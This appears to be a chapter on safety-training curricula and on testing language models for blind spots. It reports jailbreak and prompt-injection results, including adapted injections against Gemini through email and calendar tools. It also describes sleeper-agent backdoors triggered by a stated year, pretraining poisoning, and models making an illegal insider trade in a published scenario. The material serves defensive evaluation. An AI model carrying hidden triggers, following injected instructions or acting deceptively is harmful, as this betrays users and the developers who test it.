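Regret is easier to measure in refusal training. A model can always refuse a harmful request, so the best possible score is known and the failure rate measures regret. A prompt on which the model always fails is therefore a solvable level that it has not yet learned, unless the judge or label is wrong. In long agent tasks, as in the key game, a developer may not know whether a better outcome was possible.

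### Easy first, hard first or shuffled

Methods that select levels by regret change both which levels the agent trains on and when. Studies of order alone compare different sequences of the same examples. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues introduced this form of curriculum learning in 2009 and found that networks learned faster when examples were presented from easy to hard than in random order.

The advantage mostly disappeared in a much larger test. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers. They ranked each image by how consistently networks that hadn't trained on it labelled it correctly. Each run began with part of the dataset and added the rest at one of 180 rates, starting with the easiest images, the hardest or a random selection. On two standard datasets, none of the three orders was significantly better than ordinary training.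 The random order did as well as the other two, so any slight benefit came from the growing size of the training set rather than the order of the images.

Starting with easy images, but not with hard ones, did help when training was very short or when many labels were wrong. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) reached a similar conclusion in a simple mathematical model, where ordering examples by difficulty speeds up learning but hardly changes the final result.

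Language-model pretraining shows a similar pattern, though in fewer experiments. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) trained a model with half a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. For most measures of difficulty, starting with easier text put the model ahead for about the first 4 billion tokens, and then the lead shrank or disappeared. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reversed one of its orderings on a very small model and got lower accuracy through most of training, so the direction of the ordering can make some difference.

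Safety training is usually short, so the order of examples might matter more there. Kumar and colleagues compared easy-to-hard order with shuffled order, starting from models whose built-in refusals had been removed. They called an example hard if the model's own response to the prompt was closer to an unsafe response than to a safe one. The hard examples are therefore roughly the ones that mined training would pick.

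The table shows harmful response rates averaged over three benchmarks. In the last row, training starts with a small pool of the easiest examples, adds harder ones over time and samples from the current pool.

| Order of examples | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% |
| Easy to hard | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Growing pool | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% |

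Training in strict easy-to-hard order lowered the rate by 3 to 6 points. On Llama and Yi, but not on Qwen, the drop was larger than the variation between training runs. The effect is about as large as the benefit of training on the hardest half of the prompts in the refusal experiment.

The growing pool did far better on Qwen, but it changes how often each example appears as well as the order. Easy examples enter the pool early and stay in it, while the hardest ones enter just before training ends. If each batch is a uniform sample from the pool, Kumar and colleagues' schedule gives an example at rank d (from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest) about 2(1 − d) times the average number of appearances, so the easiest tenth appears about 19 times as often as the hardest tenth. Part of the gain may therefore come from training less on the prompts where the model did worst, which is the opposite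 of mining.

Kumar and colleagues' full method combines a growing pool with three training stages, and it reduced the average rate across the three models from 23.5% to 9.9%. It also updates the reference model, the fixed copy that training keeps the model close to, between stages, so this result does not show the effect of order alone either. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025), which includes harmlessness among its measures, shuffled the stages of its curriculum as a control and also favours a smooth progression from easy to hard. Kumar and colleagues did not include a shuffled run in which each example appears as often as it does in the growing pool, which they would need to separate order from selection. They also did not include a hard-to-easy run, which they would need to find out whether the direction matters.

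## How to test for blind spots

A blind spot is a kind of input on which training failed to produce safe behaviour and testing missed the failure. Developers often draw training and test inputs from the same sources, so a kind of input missing from training is usually missing from the tests too. These five steps are different ways to look for blind spots.

| Step | What it can show | What it cannot show |
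| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Hold out whole attack families | Whether resistance transfers to a technique that was not in training | How the model handles techniques that are not in the test either |
| 2. Plot failures against distance from the training data | Where resistance fades and the training set needs more examples | Failures that depend on one small detail of a prompt |
| 3. Test benign look-alikes | Whether the model resists attacks by refusing whatever resembles them | Whether it resists attacks |
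| 4. Run a broad audit that no training data imitates | Whether behaviour improved beyond the problem the developer trained on | How often rare failures will occur in use |
| 5. Search again for failures after training | Whether an attacker who adapts to the trained model can still succeed | That no failures exist, if the search finds none |

### Hold out whole attack families

Suppose a developer has 10,000 jailbreaks from ten attack families and sets aside 1,000 of them at random for testing. Every family in the test set is also in the training set, so a model can do well just by recognising the ten techniques. To measure transfer to a new technique, the developer has to keep every prompt from at least one family out of training.

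*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used prompts from 18 datasets to test classifiers that read a language model's activations and flag attacks. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a classifier for Llama-3.1-8B scored a random attack above a random harmless prompt 99.6% of the time. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, the figure fell to 91.2%, so it got the order wrong about 20 times as often. Most of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so the classifier could often get the answer right by recognising a dataset's format. A random split could hide a similar shortcut in a chat model that refuses attacks.

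The most thorough version of this test is to train one model per family, leaving out a different family each time. This tests the training method rather than the released model, because the developer will probably train the released model on all ten families. Testing that model for transfer requires an eleventh family that was left out of its training.

Developers also have to decide what counts as a family. A held-out family is most informative when it uses a different technique from every family in training. Most of the held-out attacks in the *AttentionSwitch* tests used a technique that also appeared in training.

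### Report the worst family beside the average

Suppose a model resists every prompt from nine attack families and fails on every prompt from a tenth. With 100 test prompts per family, its average attack success rate is 10%. A model that fails on 10% of the prompts in every family has the same average, but the first model has one large gap that any attacker can use once they find it. If the tenth family has only 20 of the 1,000 prompts, the average falls to 2%. Test sets commonly have unequal numbers of prompts per family. For example, in *BLINDSPOT* (2026), an agent benchmark with 22 attack families, the number of runs per family depends on how many scenarios the attack fits.

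A model's attack success rate on its worst attack family is often far above its average. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven small open models on five attack families with 50 prompts each. Llama-3-8B had the lowest average success rate, 17.2%, but attacks that disguised the text of the request succeeded 64% of the time. Gemma2-9B had a higher average, 26.0%, but a lower worst rate, 56%, though with only 50 prompts per family the difference in worst rates could be chance. *Cooking Up Risks* (2026) found a similar gap in a test of food-safety advice. The average attack success rate over twelve models was 25.5%, but the most effective attack on each model succeeded 60.6% of the time on average.

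The worst of ten families will also look bad partly by chance. If a model fails 10% of the time in every family and each family has 50 prompts, the highest of the ten observed rates will be about 17% on average. Developers should test the worst family again on new prompts before concluding that the model is weaker there than elsewhere.

Testers should also read some of the responses, because the judge's errors can create a gap or hide one. Niloy and Rahaman first used a judge that looked for stock refusal phrases, which put the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B at 40.8%. Almost half of those apparent successes were refusals that the judge had missed because they contained curly apostrophes. A language-model judge put the rate at 18.4%, but it counted partly harmful answers as successes, and nobody has yet properly checked it against human ratings. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*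 (2026), the average success rate of eight attacks was 20.0%, 26.8% or 68.3%, depending on the judging procedure.

### What zero failures can prove

If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent random tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that fails at least 1% of the time has at most a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of passing all 300 tests. Because this is less than 5%, a model that passes them all can be said, with 95% confidence, to have a failure rate below about 1%. More generally, if a model passes all n tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n.

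| Tests, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Finding no failures in a small test is weak evidence that a model is safe. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-3-8B gave no harmful answers in 73 tests, but the 95% interval for its failure rate reached 5.0%.

The limit applies to the mixture of inputs as a whole, not to each family within it. If the 300 tests contain 30 prompts from each of ten families, the failure rate for the mixture is below about 1%, but the rate for any one family could be as high as 9.5%. A developer who wants a 1% limit for every family needs about 300 tests in each.

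The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 prompts are really 30 requests, each worded in ten ways. A model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the others, so the extra wordings add less information than new requests would. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction, which divides the number of tests by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of wordings per request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 tests are worth about 158, and the upper limit rises to roughly 1.9%. This is only an approximation, but the true limit is higher than 1% whenever the results are positively correlated.

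More importantly, the limit holds only for the distribution the developer sampled. If no test prompt is in Yoruba, 300 clean results give no upper limit for the failure rate in Yoruba. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Most of the real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.

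Comparing two training sets takes far more test prompts than putting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. According to Kaur, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Most experiments on choosing training inputs used smaller test sets, so they could detect only large differences between low failure rates.

A model that fails on fewer than 1% of requests can still fail almost 10,000 times in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to estimate risks too rare for a small test to catch. The researchers estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce the bad behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. They fit a line through the ten highest estimates and extend it to predict how likely the worst prompt in, say, a million is to produce the behaviour. The forecast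 assumes that the pattern continues beyond the test and that users will send prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts.

### Plot failures against distance

Even a held-out family can contain prompts that closely resemble the training data. A developer can look past the labels by measuring how far each test prompt is from its nearest training examples, as in Wang's design for refusal training. Suppose a test of 300 attacks gives these invented results:

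| Distance from the training data | Attacks tested | Failures | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| Middle | 80 | 0 | 0% |
| Far | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| All | 300 | 6 | 2% |

The overall failure rate is only 2%, but all the failures are in the far group. That group has only 20 attacks, so its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The next step is therefore to test more far prompts rather than more near ones. If the rate stays high, far prompts are also the ones to add to the training set.

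The plot is useful only if its measure of distance is good. Similarity in wording can miss features that affect the model's behaviour, and hidden-state similarity was the better guide in the experiments on bringing back behaviours that inoculation had suppressed. No measure is likely to reveal a trigger such as a single password, because a prompt with the password is almost identical to the same prompt without it. The prompt with the password would therefore appear in the near group, where the developer expects no failures.

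### Test benign look-alikes for every framing

Each attack family in the test needs look-alikes, which are harmless prompts in the same form. If one family hides requests in stories, the look-alikes should include innocent stories, because a model can learn to refuse fiction while still answering everyday requests, as the model in *CHASE* did. An average over many kinds of look-alike could hide this failure, so the developer should report the result for the kind the model handles worst too. The developer should also keep some kinds of look-alike out of training, or the test will measure only whether the model recognises the kinds it trained on.

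Tests of defences often don't check whether models refuse harmless requests, or check with too few prompts. Niloy and Rahaman found that a system prompt reminding the model to refuse harmful requests lowered the attack success rate from 50% to 10% on one model and from 45% to 5% on another. They did not measure how often the reminder made the models refuse harmless requests, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the models refusing more requests of every kind. They tested three other defences on ten harmless prompts each. Even if a model refused none of the ten, its true rate of refusing harmless requests could be as high as 26%. A perfect score on the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest would lower that limit to about 1.2%, though only for the kinds of question it contains.

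### Run an audit that no training data imitates

Held-out families and look-alikes test the behaviour the developer set out to change. A broad audit also checks for other misbehaviour in settings the training did not cover. For instance, the audit by Kutasov and colleagues showed a difference between two training sets that had done about equally well on the test itself.

An audit can also change the task. *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) uses 1,442 harmful requests in four ways. Each model receives the plain requests, then the same requests as jailbreaks. It also chooses the better of a harmful and a harmless answer to each request, and judges whether a given answer is safe. The table gives failure rates for some of the 13 models tested, all of which are now old.

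| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreaks | Choosing an answer | Judging an answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.0% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 15.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.0% | 23.6% | 20.5% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.1% | 7.4% | 66.1% | 43.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.7% | 47.1% | 15.4% | 40.4% |

All five models look safe on plain requests. Llama 3 8B resisted most jailbreaks, yet it chose between the two answers less accurately than chance. Choosing a bad answer in a quiz is different from writing one, so these figures do not all measure harm to users. Some of the errors were refusals to choose, which made up 13.9 of the 31.6 points for Llama 2 13B. But the results would matter to a developer who plans to use the model to moderate other models' answers, and a test of refusals alone would not reveal them.

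The audit is informative only as long as its questions are not in the training data, and developers may not know what that data contains. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked public base models against 20 benchmarks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* and found that some models reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. A developer who fine-tunes such a model can't assume that a published test is new to it, even if the fine-tuning data excludes that test.

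One way to test for blind spots is to write new prompts. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) updates a 2024 safety benchmark with modernized prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average English-language safety score of 14 models was 0.06 lower on the new prompts. The models may have learned the old prompts, or the new ones may be harder, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on both versions.

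### Do published safety prompts create blind spots?

In a 2026 Aithos Foundation study, *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View*, Libert and Henselmans reported that contamination made models look worse than they are, the opposite of its usual effect. They used a well-known scenario, published in November 2023, in which a model can trade on inside information. According to the full account, Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, they wrote 200 variants with the same meaning, split equally between much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer than the original. They ran every prompt 100 times on each model and counted how often the model made the illegal trade.

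Qwen 3 made the trade in about 31% of runs with the published prompt and at similar rates with variants of nearly the same length, but almost never with much shorter or much longer ones. Llama 3.3 made it in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt and about 1% with much shorter variants. Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade. Libert and Henselmans suggest that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 were trained on the published prompt, and that this made them more likely to misbehave on it and on close variants.

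The study cannot establish that training on the published prompt causes models to fail more often near it. It has no pair of models that differ only in whether they trained on the prompt, and it does not show that the newer models did. The original researchers had marked their dataset with a string meant to help developers exclude it from training. Some older models also failed most often near the prompt, even though their training data probably ended before it was published. Aithos suggests that the prompt is just very good at eliciting the behaviour in these older models, and the same could be true of the newer ones. A shorter version of the study, *published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, calls the cause an open question.

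Wording alone can produce differences this large. *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025), an earlier Aithos study of the same scenario, found that changing the company's name moved Llama 3.3's rate from 43% to 88%. Length may matter too. Llama 3.3 also failed often on longer variants, and a much shorter version may leave out some of the pressure to break the law. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports similar sensitivity on ordinary benchmarks. Models sometimes answer the original question correctly and fail on a paraphrase, but they often do the reverse, so sensitivity to wording can be mistaken for contamination.

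A better experiment would train two copies of a model, one with the published prompt in its data and one without. An easier check would use a new, unpublished scenario that elicits the behaviour about as strongly as the published prompt, with 200 variants written in the same way. If failures were also concentrated around the new scenario, exposure in training would not be needed to explain the pattern.

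Whatever the cause, the study is a good argument against testing with a single published prompt. Testing with only the much shorter variants would have missed nearly all of Llama 3.3's failures, and testing with only the original would have overstated how often Qwen 3 fails.

### Search again after training

A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative once a developer has trained against similar ones. Google DeepMind measured this effect when it trained Gemini 2.5 to resist prompt injections (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*). The team used automated searches to find injections that worked, then fine-tuned the model on responses that ignored the injection and completed the user's task. The training included attacks through an email tool but none through a calendar tool.

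They first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts with injections that they had optimized against Gemini 2.0. These used five tools that were not in the training data. The attack success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. They then ran three automated search methods against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table gives the success rate of the best injection from each method, measured on held-out conversations.

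| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| B | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| C | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training clearly helped, as the average success rate across the six combinations of method and tool fell from 89% to 42%. But the strongest method still succeeded almost every time with the tool that was not in the training data. The model had looked much safer on the fixed test, and Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated its robustness if they had stopped there. Part of the gap between 18% and 94.6% arises because one figure covers a whole set of injections and the other only the best one found. The models also differ in more than this training, and the researchers think Gemini 2.5's greater general ability probably made the improvement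 smaller.

The result supports using several layers of defence. When Shi and colleagues added a warning not to reveal private information, method A's success rate on the calendar tool fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. Most of this protection came from the warning, which had already limited the success rate against Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%. The warning could also interfere when a user wants the model to share such information with someone they trust.

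Other defences that passed fixed tests have failed against adapted attacks. Fomin cites 2025 research in which attacks adapted to the target got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. But adapted attacks are not always stronger. Shi and colleagues compared them with older attacks on eight defences for Gemini 2.0, using three search methods. The adapted attack did at least as well in 16 of the 24 cases but worse in the other eight. They suspect that some defences gave the search poor feedback without making the model safer, much like gradient masking in image classifiers. Developers should keep running old attacks alongside the new search.

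Failures the search finds are useful for further training, but once they are in the training set they can no longer test transfer. *ReSI* (2026) uses three attack generators in each round to search for failures of the current model, starting only from requests set aside for training. The evaluation prompts stay out of this process, so they can still test transfer.

A new model needs a new search even if its predecessor did well. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found average attack success rates of 21.3%, 19.0%, 33.7% and 12.3% for four successive generations of Google's Gemma models. The third generation did worse than the second in all three runs of the experiment.

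### A hidden trigger that survived mined training

A search can also fail because nobody thinks to try the input that triggers the behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. For other models, the trigger was a fixed string. The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with fine-tuning on safe responses, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on prompts found by search.

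*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of these methods worked reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so prompts that resembled the trigger set off the behaviour less often, but the real trigger still worked. A developer who tested only on the kinds of prompt the search had found would have seen fewer failures and might have concluded that the model was safe.

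The researchers planted these triggers on purpose, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training produces them. In later attempts to reproduce the experiment with Llama models, safety training removed the behaviour in some models but not in others, depending on details such as the optimizer. In some runs, the behaviour disappeared and then returned with more training.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) suggests that the problem can begin before safety training. Researchers planted a trigger for a harmful command in 0.1% of the pretraining data of a 4-billion-parameter model. After three stages of clean training, the trigger still produced the command at least once in 32 tries for about 92% of test prompts. The model never produced it on a set of ordinary requests. A different kind of trigger worked for only 10% to 14% of prompts.

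Random testing is very unlikely to reveal such a trigger. If one request in ten million contains it, 300,000 random tests have only about a 3% chance of including it. Methods that examine the model's activations may help narrow the search. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one such method on a rebuilt sleeper agent that responds to a deployment marker. The prompts it ranked highest included "you are now deployed". None of them triggered the behaviour, but they would give a developer a good idea of where to look.

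A developer can also use planted triggers to check the search itself, by hiding one in a copy of the model, giving the copy to testers who do not know the trigger, and recording how often they find it. Kaur shows why checking the search matters. Suppose a search finds a serious failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, and a model is equally likely to be either before the search. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to 10%. If the search instead finds a failure in 85% of acceptable models, the chance falls only to 40%. Each complete search counts as one test, however many prompts it tries, because later prompts depend on the results of earlier ones.
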